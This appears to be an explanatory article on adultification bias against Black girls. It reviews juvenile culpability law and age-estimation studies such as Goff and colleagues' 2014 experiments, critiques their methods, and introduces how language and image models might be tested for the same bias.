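# Testing AI models for adultification of Black girls with measures of perceived age and culpability

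## Adultification, culpability in juvenile law, and the models being tested

Adultification means perceiving a child as more adult than her age because of the group she belongs to, regardless of how she behaves. American research usually compares Black children with White children of the same age, whom adults tend to see as younger, more innocent and less responsible for their actions. Phillip Goff and colleagues published the best-known experiments on boys in 2014, and a Georgetown survey about girls followed in 2017. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) applied such measures to AI systems that generate text or images. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so.

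### Two meanings of the word

Researchers who study family life use "adultification" in a different sense. Burton (2007), in *Childhood Adultification in Economically Disadvantaged Families*, drew on five long-running ethnographies of children in low-income families and used the word for children who gain adult knowledge early and take on adult work at home. An example is a ten-year-old who fetches her brother from school, cooks dinner and knows which bill is overdue. A teacher who says she acts older than ten may well be right, so adultification in this sense doesn't require an observer to misjudge the child. Bernard, in *Exploring the predictors and outcomes of the adultification of adolescents*, tested part of Burton's model on data from a large national survey of adolescents, measuring adultification by whether people saw themselves as having had such an adolescence.

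Adultification, in the sense that concerns courts and that Castleman and Korolova looked for in AI models, is a stereotype. *Girlhood Interrupted* (Epstein, Blake and González, 2017), the report on the Georgetown survey, distinguishes this stereotype from children taking on adult duties. It describes the stereotype as based on how adults perceive children "in the absence of knowledge of children's behavior". This suggests testing for it by telling people a girl's age and race but nothing about her conduct, so that any difference in their answers cannot come from what she did.

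Ratings can still reflect what respondents believe about how these girls live, so the two meanings of adultification overlap. One item in the Georgetown questionnaire asked how often Black (or White) females take on adult responsibilities. A respondent who thinks of girls looking after their siblings may answer "a great deal" without meaning that the girls are any less innocent.

Recent work still combines two meanings of adultification. *Protective Relationships, Adultification, and Sexual Risk Among Black Adolescent Girls* (Crooks, Snow Hill and colleagues, 2026) defines it as both early exposure to adult-like roles and the social perception that a child is more mature than her age warrants. In the study, 575 Black girls aged 9 to 18 answered questions about their own experience, including looking and acting "grown". Scores based on these answers measure what the girls experience rather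 than what a stranger assumes on seeing them, so they should not be compared with scores for strangers' perceptions.

Epstein and colleagues trace the stereotype to slavery, when slaveholders put Black children as young as two or three to work and punished ordinary childish behaviour severely. The stereotype of Black girls also draws on caricatures of Black women, chiefly the angry and domineering "Sapphire" and the hypersexual "Jezebel". The education scholar Monique Morris uses the term "age compression" for the result, in which adults interpret a girl's loudness or defiance as they would a grown woman's. This is why researchers testing for adultification of girls often ask about sexual knowledge or sassiness alongside age and blame.

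### Youth and culpability in American law

Culpability is the degree of blame a person deserves for an act, and American law treats children as less culpable than adults. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Christopher Simmons, whom a Missouri court had sentenced to death for a murder he planned and committed at 17. The Court held, five to four, that the Constitution forbids executing people for crimes they committed before age 18. It gave three reasons.

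- **Immaturity.** Young people act on impulse and have an underdeveloped sense of responsibility, so the same act is less blameworthy in them.
- **Susceptibility to outside influence.** They give way more easily to pressure from their peers, and they have little power to leave a bad home or neighbourhood.
- **Unformed character.** Their traits are still changing, which makes even a terrible crime weak evidence that the person is beyond reform.

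Seven years later, in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the principle as juveniles' "diminished culpability and greater prospects for reform". Both prisoners in the case were 14 at the time of the killings, and state law required sentences of life without parole. The Court struck down the automatic sentence but still allowed life without parole for young killers if the sentencer first considered the offender's youth.

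The rule in *Roper* depends on the defendant's date of birth, which a birth certificate settles, so a juror's impression of the defendant's face cannot take the protection away. Perception can have more influence when someone must decide how much weight youth deserves, as the sentencer must after *Miller*. A similar decision came earlier in Evan Miller's own case, when an Alabama appeals court cited the 14-year-old's "mental maturity" among its grounds for upholding his transfer to adult court. Knowing a defendant's age does not guarantee mercy either. Simmons's prosecutor told the jury that his being seventeen was scary and the opposite of mitigating.

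Epstein and colleagues argue that any leniency towards a child depends on the decision-maker first recognising that the person is a child. A girl who is not seen as a child may lose leniency that the law allows her.

The law on police questioning refers almost directly to apparent age, meaning how old a person looks to others. In *J. D. B. v. North Carolina* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a 13-year-old boy whom an officer took out of class. Police and school staff questioned him behind a closed door for at least half an hour, without the warnings about silence and a lawyer that police must give a suspect in custody. Whether a suspect is in custody depends on whether a reasonable person in that position would have felt free to leave. The Court held that a child's age counts in deciding this if the officer knew it or if it would have been "objectively apparent to a reasonable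 officer". A child who looks several years older than she is, and whose birth date nobody has checked, therefore has a weaker claim to have her age considered. A judge can find that a reasonable officer would have recognized her as a child, but only after the questioning has ended.

*Girlhood Interrupted* describes a case in which New York police arrested a 15-year-old Black girl for using a student transit card that is valid only for people under 19. They did not believe her about her age, or either of her parents on the telephone. They kept her in handcuffs until her mother brought a birth certificate to the station, and a hospital then treated her wrists. The incident shows that a wrong guess about age can harm a girl, but without a White girl in the same situation for comparison, it cannot show that race caused the guess. Epstein and colleagues call for more research on mistaken estimates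 of Black girls' ages.

Courts have begun to use the idea of adultification. In March 2025 the Center on Gender Justice & Opportunity at Georgetown Law, with the National Council of Juvenile and Family Court Judges (NCJFCJ), published *Adultification Bias Against Black Girls*, a bench card, or short guide that judges can consult while hearing cases. The card singles out two decisions, the sentence and whether a child is competent to stand trial. The worry about competency is that a judge who finds a girl mature will also assume that she can follow the proceedings. The card advises judges to use a girl's first name, to avoid "young lady" and "defendant", and, when a police report describes a "belligerent attitude", to ask which facts support the phrase. The Center presented the card to judges at a webinar in June 2025, and its October 2025 training outline for judges also covers sentencing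 and competency.

Some courts had taken up the idea earlier. A Washington State appeals court wrote in a 2022 opinion that "adultification is real and can lead to harsher sentences", as quoted in the Center for Policing Equity's *The Adultification of Black Children*. *A Path Toward Race-Conscious Standards for Youth*, an article by a lawyer who litigated such cases at Seattle University's law school, describes how advocates used the research to explain racial disparities in sentences and in transfers to adult court.

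None of this measures how often adultification changes an outcome. The NCJFCJ reports that judges give Black girls more severe dispositions than White girls even after accounting for offence, prior record and age, and calls adultification "likely one cause". That wording is fair because the gap could have several causes, and separating adultification from the others requires testing the perception itself.

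### Four judgements about one girl

The bench card defines adultification bias as the perception of Black girls as "older and less innocent", which combines two perceptions. Castleman and Korolova begin by describing Black girls as "presumed to be more defiant, sexually intimate, and culpable". Studies that use the term can therefore measure different things, and an example helps distinguish them. Suppose a guard stops a 13-year-old at the door of a shop and finds an unpaid lipstick in her coat pocket.

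How old is she? The guard guesses 16. Her school card can prove him wrong, by exactly three years.

Perceived innocence is how much people see a child as harmless and in need of care and protection. For example, a guard who has read a girl's school card and knows she is 13 may still see no reason to call her mother before he calls the police.

A friend may have slipped the lipstick into the girl's pocket. Someone who assumes she stole it is presuming guilt, and may do so whatever age they think she is.

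Perceived culpability is how responsible someone thinks the girl is, assuming she did it. The three reasons in *Roper* concern this question, since Simmons had confessed and the justices were not deciding whether he did it. In the shop example, the girl might admit the theft and explain that older friends dared her. One listener might see her as a child who gave in to pressure, while another might see her as a thief and dismiss the dare as an excuse.

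The answers can influence one another. A person who thinks she is 16 has some reason to expect better judgement from her, and so to blame her more. But one answer does not establish another. A study that found that adults overestimate Black girls' ages would not have shown that they blame those girls more, or vice versa. Punishment is a further step, since a manager may ban her from the shop because of any of the four answers.

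The questions also differ in whether a researcher can check the answers. Age has a correct answer, so an estimate can be wrong for a single girl. Guilt does too, although written test cases often leave it open on purpose. Innocence and culpability have no true score, so the evidence has to be a difference between groups, such as more blame for a Black girl than for a White girl of the same age in the same lipstick case.

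Writers easily confuse guilt with culpability. In summarising Goff's work on boys, Epstein and colleagues write in one place that people view Black boys as guilty of suspected crimes and in another that people assign them greater culpability. The evidence for boys and girls also differs. Goff's well-known age estimates came from photographs of boys, while the 325 adults in the Georgetown survey answered questions about girls but did not estimate ages in years.

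### The models

The tests involve three kinds of AI system. A language model produces text in reply to text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text, so that it learns which words tend to follow which, and then adjust it using ratings of its answers, partly to make offensive replies rarer. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama models. An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX, produces a picture from a written request like "a 13-year-old girl waiting for a bus". A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images, so a user can upload a photograph and ask how old the person in it looks.

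These systems have different roles in an experiment. In a study of people, a rater judges a target. A language model can replace the rater when the target is a girl in a written description, and a vision-language model can do so when she is in a photograph. An image generator instead creates a new target, a fictional girl with no date of birth, and a person or another program must then judge how old she looks.

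Language models may have adultification bias because their training material comes from people, though developers try to remove such patterns. Castleman and Korolova found that publicly available models could define the bias accurately, with examples. But studies have found that people who know of a bias and reject it can still act on it, so Castleman and Korolova set out to learn whether the same is true of models.

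Adultification by language models could matter in schools and policing. A teacher might ask a model what to do about two girls who quarrelled in class and receive a harsher suggestion for one of them. A police officer might use a model to turn rough notes into a report. If the draft calls a 13-year-old a "young woman", a prosecutor and a judge will read that phrase in her file. The NCJFCJ already tells judges to ask whether risk-assessment tools adequately account for a juvenile's age, and the same question applies to language models. Castleman and Korolova call such effects allocative harms, meaning that someone gets a worse decision.

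Social media adds representational harm, in which a picture or its wording demeans a group. Meta has built its models into Instagram and WhatsApp, where children use them and adults see what they produce. Castleman and Korolova cite experiments in which biased text and images about Black people influenced participants' judgements in simulated criminal cases, so a stream of pictures that make Black girls look grown could in principle affect how viewers treat real girls. Even small details may make a girl look grown. One of the Black teenagers who carried out the research in *Transformative truths*, a photography project about social media in the American South, chose a picture of a young girl with coloured hair and beads. She explained that people call the style cute on a child that age but "too grown" on a teenager.

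## Age estimates from photographs of boys

*The Essence of Innocence* (Goff, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in which American students and police officers guessed the ages of boys in photographs. The researchers left out girls because boys make up about 71% of the children American police arrest, and they list this choice among the limitations.

### The photograph task

The raters in Study 2 of the paper were 59 students, nearly all of them White. Each student read eight sheets, each showing a boy aged 10 to 17 with a short account of why police had arrested him. In one account, a Black boy named Kishawn Thompkins had tried to drown a cat in his backyard. Four of the eight boys faced misdemeanour charges, such as shoplifting or possessing drug paraphernalia, and four faced felony charges, such as arson or armed carjacking. For each boy, the student estimated his age and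 then rated how responsible he was for the act.

Each student rated eight boys of one race, either Black, White or Latino, and about 20 students rated each race. Different groups of students therefore rated each race, whereas the same students rated both kinds of crime. A student who sees only Black boys is less likely to suspect that the experiment is about race, but one group may happen to contain more people who tend to guess higher ages.

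Goff and colleagues matched the photographs, within age ranges, on attractiveness and on racial stereotypicality, meaning how typical of his race a boy looks. They started at age ten because their own earlier survey had found no racial difference in perceived innocence below that age. Their scoring gives two quantities:

age error = estimated age − actual age

racial age gap = mean age error for Black boys − mean age error for White boys

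A rater who guesses that a 13-year-old boy is 16 makes an age error of +3, and one who guesses 12 makes an error of −1. If raters overestimate Black boys' ages by three years and White boys' ages by two, the racial age gap is one year. If they overestimate both groups' ages equally, the gap is zero, even if the age error is large.

### Students and police officers

Study 3a repeated the task with 60 officers from a large city police department, 44 of them White. Each officer rated 12 boys of one race. The table gives the mean errors in years for both experiments and the racial age gap calculated from them.

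| Raters and charge | Black boys | White boys | Latino boys | Racial age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, felony | 4.53 | 2.57 | 2.42 | 1.96 |
| Students, misdemeanour | 2.19 | 2.78 | 2.58 | −0.59 |
| Officers, felony | 4.59 | −0.86 | 2.27 | 5.45 |
| Officers, misdemeanour | 2.46 | 0.41 | 3.10 | 2.05 |

Among students, a felony charge added 2.34 years to the average error in age estimates for Black boys and almost nothing for the other boys. For misdemeanours, students guessed slightly higher ages for White boys than for Black boys, but the difference was not statistically significant.

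The officers' gap also grew with the seriousness of the charge. For misdemeanours, they judged Black boys about two years older, relative to their true ages, than White boys. A felony charge widened the gap by 3.40 years, of which 2.13 came from higher guesses for Black boys and 1.27 from lower guesses for White boys.

Police officers and students overestimated the ages of Black felony suspects by almost the same amount (4.59 and 4.53 years). Students also overestimated the ages of White felony suspects, by two and a half years, while officers underestimated them by almost a year. The gap between errors for Black and White suspects was therefore nearly three times as large among officers (5.45 years) as among students (1.96 years). Most of that difference comes from officers judging White boys to be younger than students did, so it doesn't show that officers adultify Black boys much more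 than students do.

Goff and colleagues included Latino boys to test whether any group with a criminal stereotype would look older. The students' answers suggested not, but officers overestimated Latino boys' ages under both charges. For misdemeanours, the officers' errors were at least as large for Latino boys as for Black boys, so that result is better described as a difference between White boys and both other groups.

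### What "4.5 years" refers to

The best-known result of these experiments is that adults see Black boys as about four and a half years older than they are. That figure comes from the two felony averages, 4.53 and 4.59, so it applies only to boys whom raters believed police had arrested for a serious crime. It is the difference between the boys' estimated and true ages, not the difference between estimates for Black and White boys.

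Goff and colleagues used the students' 4.53-year overestimate for Black felony suspects to calculate that a Black boy would look like a legal adult at roughly 13 and a half. The same calculation for White felony suspects, whose ages the students overestimated by 2.57 years, gives about 15 and a half. The American Psychological Association's press release, *Black boys viewed as older, less innocent than whites, research finds* (2014), quoted a co-author as saying that "in some cases" people may view Black children as adults at 13. The Center for Policing Equity, which Goff co-founded, has since written that Black children are "often treated as adults by age 13, if not well before", without mentioning felonies.

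An average error of four years does not by itself show racial bias, because people often overestimate young people's ages. Thorley (2021), in *How old was he?*, asked 112 White participants at an Australian university to estimate the ages of 12 Black and 12 White men aged 18 to 41. The pictures were not linked to any crime, and some showed the men in a digitally added hat or sunglasses. Participants overestimated by 4.33 years on average, with no significant difference between Black and White men. The average size of their errors, whether too high or too low, was about half a year larger for Black men. White raters can therefore be less accurate at judging the age of Black faces without systematically judging them older than White faces.

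Those were grown men, and the usual error for children seems to be smaller. Bridgewater and Yates (2025), in *Adults’ perceptions of children’s age*, showed 400 Californian students headshots from a long-running study of 245 children, photographed at ages 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Raters overestimated the four-year-olds' ages by nearly two years and the 12-year-olds' by about eight months. They were told only that they would see "pictures of people", with no mention of a crime. Bridgewater and Yates suggest that the errors in the 2014 experiments were larger because raters believed they were looking at young offenders. This is plausible, though those experiments also included older boys and used different photographs.

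### The dehumanization measure

To explain the age estimates, Goff and colleagues theorized that people protect children because they regard childhood as a distinct and innocent stage of human life. Under this theory, people who regard a group as less than fully human protect its children less and see them as closer to adults.

The researchers tested for this with a version of the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task. Participants press one of two keys to sort typically Black or typically White names, and use the same two keys to sort words for apes and for big cats such as lions and tigers. Black names share a key with apes in one round and with big cats in the other. On this measure, someone who sorts faster when Black names and apes share a key has an implicit association between Black people and apes. The researchers chose big cats as the comparison because earlier raters had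 thought them more violent, more negative and more closely connected with Africa than apes, so a general dislike of Black people should not produce the same result.

The task came from *Not yet human* (2008), in which Goff and other colleagues found that White participants shown subliminal images of apes were more likely to approve of a police beating when the victim was Black, but not when he was White.

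In the photograph experiments, raters with stronger associations made larger errors in estimating Black boys' ages. Among students, the correlation was .66 for misdemeanours and .75 for felonies; among officers, it was .87 and .84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Neither a questionnaire on attitudes to Black people nor an implicit test of racial preference predicted the errors. Officers with stronger associations also judged White boys to be younger, with a correlation of −.70.

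Each of these correlations rests on about 20 people, so Goff and colleagues warn against overinterpreting them. With 20 people, a correlation of .75 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about .46 and .90. The officers' correlation of .87 would mean that a few minutes of timed sorting accounted for three quarters of the variation in their age errors, which is a surprisingly large share for such a short test.

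The students took the sorting test after rating the boys, and those who had rated Black boys showed stronger associations than the other students. The rating task may therefore have raised the scores that were supposed to explain the ratings. The officers took the test first, which avoids this problem. But when the researchers tested whether the association explained how race and crime together affected the officers' age estimates, the result was not significant (p = .31). They attributed this to the small sample and turned to the separate correlations instead.

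### Priming with animal names

A correlation cannot show that the association causes the age errors, so in Study 4 Goff and colleagues tried to trigger the association through subliminal priming. They asked 82 students, none of them Black, to watch a point on a screen and press a key whenever something flashed beside it. The flashes were names of apes for some students and names of big cats for the others, each shown for 30 milliseconds.

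The students then filled in a survey on how natural and clear-cut a category "children" is, with a picture of Black or White children in the corner of the page. Finally, they rated six boys of the same race as the children in the picture, each accused of a crime.

After exposure to the cat names, a felony charge affected age estimates only for Black boys, much as in Study 2. After exposure to the ape names, the charge had a larger effect for Black boys and the opposite effect for White boys, whom students judged younger when the crime was a felony. The ape names also led students to see childhood as a less distinct category when the picture showed Black children. This change statistically accounted for the effect of the ape names on age estimates for Black felony suspects.

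Study 4 is the only age experiment that manipulated dehumanization, so the causal claim depends heavily on it. It had about 20 students for each combination of race and prime, and its method, social priming, has since lost credibility. Replication Index, a blog critical of much research in this area, dates the turn against social priming to 2012, when Doyen and colleagues reported failing to replicate a famous priming study. The blog's author elsewhere blames very small samples in the early work. Study 4 took its procedure from a handbook chapter co-written by John Bargh, whose 1996 research the blog gives as an example. Doubts about the method do not refute Study 4's result, but a single priming experiment of this size needs a larger replication before it can support a causal claim.

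### The link to police force

In Study 3a, the police department's internal affairs bureau helped the researchers match officers' test scores to their personnel files. For every incident involving someone under 18, boy or girl, the researchers gave the force used a weight from 1 (a wrist lock) to 8 (deadly force). For each officer, they then subtracted the total for all other minors from the total for Black minors.

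Officers with stronger Black–ape associations had used more force against Black minors relative to minors of other races. An officer one standard deviation higher on the association measure was about 0.41 standard deviations higher on the force measure, after adjustment for factors such as the neighbourhood where the officer worked and how many suspects had resisted arrest. The figure was 0.57 in Study 3b, in which 116 officers took the tests without seeing any photographs. More than half the officers in each study had never used force on a minor, so the results depend on the records of the rest.

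Goff and colleagues note that the cause could run the other way, since violent encounters with Black children might create the association. The evidence connecting force to age estimates is even more limited. Officers with a larger racial disparity in their use of force overestimated Black boys' ages more, but that finding is based on only the 20 or so officers who had rated Black boys.

### Faces, samples and missing comparisons

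Each student saw four faces for each type of crime. If one of the four Black boys in the felony set had an early moustache, his photograph alone could noticeably raise the average age estimate. Bridgewater and Yates criticise the experiment for this reason and say more pictures would have strengthened its conclusions. Matching on attractiveness does not solve the problem, because two equally attractive 14-year-olds can look years apart in age. Goff and colleagues checked in advance that the Black and White children in the Study 4 survey's group pictures looked equally old, but they report no such check for the suspects' photographs.

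Rotating the crimes among the faces would also have helped, so that one rater saw a boy described as a shoplifter and another saw the same boy described as an arsonist. The paper describes no rotation. The researchers instead gave boys crimes that suited their ages, to avoid accusing a ten-year-old of rape or carjacking. Without rotation, a difference in age estimates between felonies and misdemeanours may partly reflect differences between the faces. The raters also never saw the boys without an accusation, so there is no baseline for how old they looked.

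The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups were small. Students who rated Black felony suspects disagreed far more than those who rated White ones, with standard deviations of 4.05 and 1.79 years. A student one standard deviation above the average for Black boys overestimated age by about eight and a half years, enough to take a 14-year-old for a man of 22. A few such raters can raise the mean in a group of 20. These standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about zero to four years for the students' felony gap. The officers' interval is roughly three to eight years, so their gap is much harder to attribute to chance. Both intervals account only for the choice of raters, and a different set of photographs could change the results further.

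Some of the printed statistics are also inconsistent with each other. The F statistic compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and a reader can approximate it from the means and standard deviations. For the officers' Black–White felony gap, this gives about 23, whereas Goff and colleagues report 73.98. Both values are clearly significant, so that finding holds. For the difference between Black and Latino felony suspects, the recalculated value is about 4, which is borderline significant, whereas the reported value is 12.09. A misprinted standard deviation or a different way of estimating the variation could explain the mismatch, but the claim that officers judged Black felony suspects older than Latino ones is less certain than it appears.

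A difference in the order of tasks also weakens the comparison between students and officers. Officers completed the questionnaire on attitudes to Black people and both sorting tests before they saw any photographs, and students completed them afterwards. Officers who had just sorted Black and White names may have been thinking about race, or about how their answers would look, when they judged the boys.

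### Later studies

A direct replication would repeat the original task, including the felonies and misdemeanours, with new raters. Bridgewater and Yates reviewed the field in late 2025 and identified only a handful of studies of how adults perceive children's ages, none of which was a direct replication. Researchers have instead asked related questions with other photographs, and their results disagree.

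NC State's *The Older People Think a Black Child Is, the More Likely They* (2021) reports that Alison Cooke and Amy Halberstadt found no racial gap in perceived age when they asked 152 parents to estimate the ages of 40 children from still photographs. Half the children were Black and half White, and all were aged 10 to 13. The result fits the idea that the gap appears only with a serious accusation, but it doesn't test that idea because none of the children was accused of anything. The parents misread Black children as angry more often than White children, and the older they thought a Black child was, the more often they made that mistake. Perceived age may therefore matter to how adults treat an individual Black child even when there is no average gap.

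Bridgewater and Yates's summary says that raters judged Black children younger than other children until about age six, and older from then on. The numbers in their main table contradict this. They imply that Black children looked about 0.7 years older than the average across groups at age four, and that the difference had almost disappeared by age 12. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the study is not usable evidence for or against a racial age gap at the ages Goff's team examined. It is still a far better test than Goff's of how adults judge ordinary faces, because it used about 1,000 images with roughly 16 ratings of each. Its raters were also mostly Latino, Asian or multiracial students, whereas Goff's were mostly White.

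In a small pilot for *Same crime, same time?* (Koch, Burd and Mendle, 2023), 44 students saw full-body pictures of 12-year-olds who looked more or less physically mature. Looking mature significantly raised the estimated age of Black boys but not of White boys. Headshots leave out the body, so physical development may affect the impression a boy makes in person more than experiments with faces can show.

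The closest follow-up to the dehumanization studies is *Examining the Consequences of Dehumanization and Adultification*. Participants took an implicit dehumanization test, estimated the age of a young person in a picture, and then read about that person's altercation with police. They dehumanized Black targets more than White ones, but their dehumanization scores were unrelated to how much they overestimated the targets' ages, whereas the 2014 experiments found correlations of .66 to .87. Participants who saw the young person as older regarded the officer's force as more justified and less severe. The pictures included girls, and the effect on perceived age was strongest for Black girls.

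## Whether Black girls are judged older in years

Very few studies have asked adults to guess girls' ages, and together they do not show that adults see Black girls as older in years than White girls. The main evidence that they do is the experiment on dehumanization and police force just described, which found the strongest effect on perceived age for Black girls. Two other studies with photographs of girls found no reliable gap, though neither included girls aged 14 to 17. In the larger one, the average age estimate for 12-year-olds was higher for White girls.

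### The transit-card arrest and the Georgetown survey

Epstein and colleagues write that Black girls are "often mistakenly perceived to be biologically older than they are". Their only example is an arrest over a student transit card.

In 2012, police in Harlem arrested Alexis Sumpter, aged 15, after rejecting her student fare card because of her age. The officers must have thought she was at least 19, four years older than she was. Her appearance may not have been the only reason. Officers who suspect a passenger of dodging a fare may distrust whatever she tells them, and these officers also disbelieved both her parents. The case doesn't show how common such errors are, because newspapers have no reason to report on students whom police believe. Measuring that would require records of how often officers challenge Black and White girls' cards, and how often the girls were entitled to them.

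The Georgetown survey does not give the missing estimate in years. It named an age bracket and asked how much Black or White girls in it "seem older than their age", so a respondent could answer "a great deal" while knowing how old the girls were. Summaries tend to lose the distinction between seeming older and being judged older in years. The Nation covered the survey under the headline *Adults Think Black Girls Are Older Than They Are*. Bridgewater and Yates write that respondents were more likely to perceive Black girls aged five and up as older than their stated age, which also sounds like an estimate in years.

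Much of the later work on girls examines behaviour or experience instead of age. In an experiment on American public opinion in *I Am a Child*, respondents who read a written case saw Black girls as "acting older than their age". The *Risk, Adultification, Messaging, and Protection Scale (RAMPS)* collects Black girls' own reports of looking or acting older than they are, and of other people telling them so. The Root reports that Georgetown followed up the survey with focus groups of Black women and girls aged from 12 to over 60. These methods can show that a girl seems mature to others, or often hears that she does, but not that anyone mistakes a 13-year-old for a 16-year-old.

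### A thousand headshots

The largest study to ask for ages in years is Bridgewater and Yates's Californian study, which followed the same children from age 4 to 12. Each student estimated the ages of 50 children from headshots, on a scale from 1 to 20 years, and rated each child's skin tone and race. The headshots, taken from video, showed each child from the shoulders up with a neutral expression, to keep out clues from height and clothing. Nearly half of the children were Latino, 18% were Black and 11% were White.

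Students judged boys to be older than girls until about age five and a half, and girls to be older than boys after that. By age 12, the difference was about seven months in the statistical model. Bridgewater and Yates had predicted the highest age estimates for girls with darker skin, but the results did not support this. The difference between girls and boys was an estimated tenth of a year smaller among Black children, which was not statistically significant (p = .72).

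Bridgewater's 2023 dissertation analysed the same ratings and includes each group's average age estimate. The table shows these averages for girls, and the racial age gap (the Black average minus the White average) for both sexes.

| Age when photographed | Black girls | White girls | Gap for girls | Gap for boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.65 | 6.19 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 7.88 | 7.52 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
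| 8 | 9.36 | 9.32 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 10.50 | 10.62 | −0.12 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 12.76 | 13.63 | −0.87 | 0.31 |

Black boys looked older than White boys at every age. Black girls initially looked older than White girls, but the gap shrank as the children grew and then reversed. By age 12, students judged White girls to be more than ten months older than Black girls. In these averages, the finding that girls look older than boys also doesn't hold for Black children. At 12, White girls looked 1.2 years older than White boys, while Black girls and Black boys looked the same age.

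These gaps are too uncertain to show that White girls look older at 12. Judging by the number of ratings, the bottom row compares about 15 Black girls with nine White girls, and children of the same age differ a good deal in how old they look. Given that variation, the true gap at 12 could be anywhere from White girls looking about two years older to Black girls looking a few months older. Still, the averages are a reason not to assume that a gap found among boys also exists among girls. The girls' figures are hard to reconcile with a gap of several years, like the one Goff's police officers showed for boys accused of felonies, at least for ordinary portraits of 12-year-olds.

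The 2025 article's summary contradicts its main table. In the summary, Black children go from looking younger than others to looking older as they age. The dissertation's averages show the opposite, with Black children of both sexes looking about five months older than all other children at age four and about two months younger at 12. The coefficient in the table has the same direction as these averages, so the summary is probably wrong. This isn't certain, because the article's model used the race each student perceived, whereas the dissertation's groups appear to follow the race caregivers reported.

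### Why skin tone and race can give different answers

In the 2025 article, students gave lower age estimates to children they saw as darker-skinned until about age six, and higher estimates after that. In the same model, the coefficient for Black children instead falls with age. The two effects can move in opposite directions, even though students rated Black children as by far the darkest group, because the model estimates each effect while holding the other feature constant. The race coefficient therefore compares Black children with other children whose skin tone students rated the same.

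An invented example shows how the two can diverge. Suppose each extra point of darkness on a seven-point scale adds 0.2 years to the estimate. Suppose also that a Black child gets an estimate 0.3 years lower than a non-Black child with the same skin tone rating, and that Black children's ratings average two points darker. Then:

average difference = −0.3 + (2 × 0.2) = +0.1 years

Raters judge Black children to be slightly older on average, even though the coefficient for race is negative. The overall difference is the relevant measure of whether adults see Black girls as older, because a police officer or teacher sees a girl's skin and race together.

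The coefficient for race is also shaky because it compares children with the same skin tone, and few non-Black children in the sample were as dark as most of the Black children. At age 12, skin tone ratings averaged 6.1 out of 7 for Black children, with little spread, against 3.7 for Latino children and 2.4 for White children. The estimate therefore depends largely on the assumption that the effect of skin tone is linear across the whole scale.

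Small changes in the analysis of these ratings have changed the result. Bridgewater's dissertation found no significant effect of race. With race removed from the model, darker-skinned children looked older at every age, by about 0.13 years per point on the skin-tone scale. A separate analysis of the four-year-olds also found that darker skin went with higher age estimates, contrary to the article's main model. At age 12, once the analysis accounted for puberty, girls with lighter skin looked older, by about 1.3 years for a four-point difference in skin tone. Skin tone made no difference for boys.

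Each student estimated a child's age and rated the child's skin tone from the same picture, so Bridgewater and Yates warn against treating one as the cause of the other. A student who thinks a child looks older might also see her skin differently. For girls, the study shows no stable effect of skin tone that could be treated as a racial age gap.

### Parents' estimates and misread anger

Cooke and Halberstadt's study of parents, which found no racial gap in perceived age, included girls as well as boys. Reynolds (2021) explains in *People are more likely to misread a black child as angry* that parents watched 40 clips of children showing happiness, sadness, disgust, surprise or fear, and named the emotion in each. They estimated each child's age from a neutral expression. Their average estimate was 10.6 years, near the bottom of the children's range of 10 to 13, so they do not seem to have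 shared the students' tendency to guess too high.

None of the children in the clips was angry. The odds that a parent would see anger anyway were 27% higher for a Black child than for a White child, according to the abstract that NC State published with its announcement. For Black children only, those odds rose 4% with each extra year of perceived age. This effect is modest, since the odds would be only about 12% higher for a Black child who looked three years older than another.

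The abstract reports girls and boys together, and opposite gaps can offset each other in a combined average. In the Californian photographs at age 10, for example, the gap was positive for boys and slightly negative for girls. The parents' result is therefore good evidence against a large gap in both sexes, but weaker evidence about girls alone.

### Puberty

Black girls begin puberty earlier than White girls on average, and Epstein and colleagues suggest that this may make them look older. Physical development does affect age estimates. In the Californian study, the children answered questions at age 12 about their growth, skin, body hair and other changes. Students, who saw only the children's heads and shoulders, judged them about 1.6 years older for each additional point on this puberty scale. When the analysis held puberty constant, girls no longer looked older than boys, which suggests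 that earlier development explains most of that difference.

In their pilot study, Koch and colleagues directly tested how physical development affects perceived age. They edited pictures of 12-year-olds to change height and build, including breast development for girls, hid the faces and put every child in the same school uniform. Students judged the more developed girls to be older than the less developed ones, whether the girls were Black or White. The highest average estimate was 14.3 years, for the more developed White girl. The pilot used only one picture for each combination of race, sex and development, so it cannot measure a racial age gap, but its results don't suggest that Black girls look older than White girls when their bodies are equally mature.

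If Black girls in a set of photographs look older because more of them have started puberty, raters may be responding to visible development rather than race. To show adultification, an experiment would need to find higher age estimates for a Black girl than for an equally developed White girl. A girl whom police mistake for an adult suffers the same harm either way, but the remedy may differ. Teaching officers how much 12-year-olds vary in development could help those who misread puberty, but it would do little about a racial stereotype.

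Earlier puberty does not straightforwardly explain the Californian results, because it should have made the Black girls look older at 12, and they did not. The dissertation also reports puberty inconsistently. A table shows that children with darker skin tended to be further along in puberty (a correlation of .23), but the accompanying text describes the opposite.

Bridgewater and Yates describe an experiment in which Carter and colleagues gave elementary school teachers written cases about 10-year-old girls, with drawings of Black or White girls at different stages of puberty. Although the teachers knew the girls' age, they expected early-developing girls to do worse academically and socially. They expected early-developing Black girls to have more problems than early-developing White girls, both in getting along with others and in taking in information. Asking the teachers only for the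 girls' ages in years would not have revealed this difference.

### What the photographs leave out

As with boys, a gap for girls might appear only when adults think the child has done something wrong. None of the studies in Bridgewater and Yates's review asked adults to estimate the ages of accused girls from pictures. But the gap may not depend on an accusation, since participants in the dehumanization experiment estimated age before they read about the altercation with police.

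Age may matter as much as the accusation. Goff's photographs included boys up to 17, while the Californian ones stop at 12 and the parents' at 13. Sumpter was 15, and mistaking a girl for a legal adult takes a much smaller error at 16 than at 12. The existing results are a poor guide to these older girls. Students' errors shrank steadily between ages 4 and 12, but makeup, adult clothing and a grown woman's height could reverse the trend at later ages. Earlier puberty should matter less by 16, when most girls of every group look physically mature.

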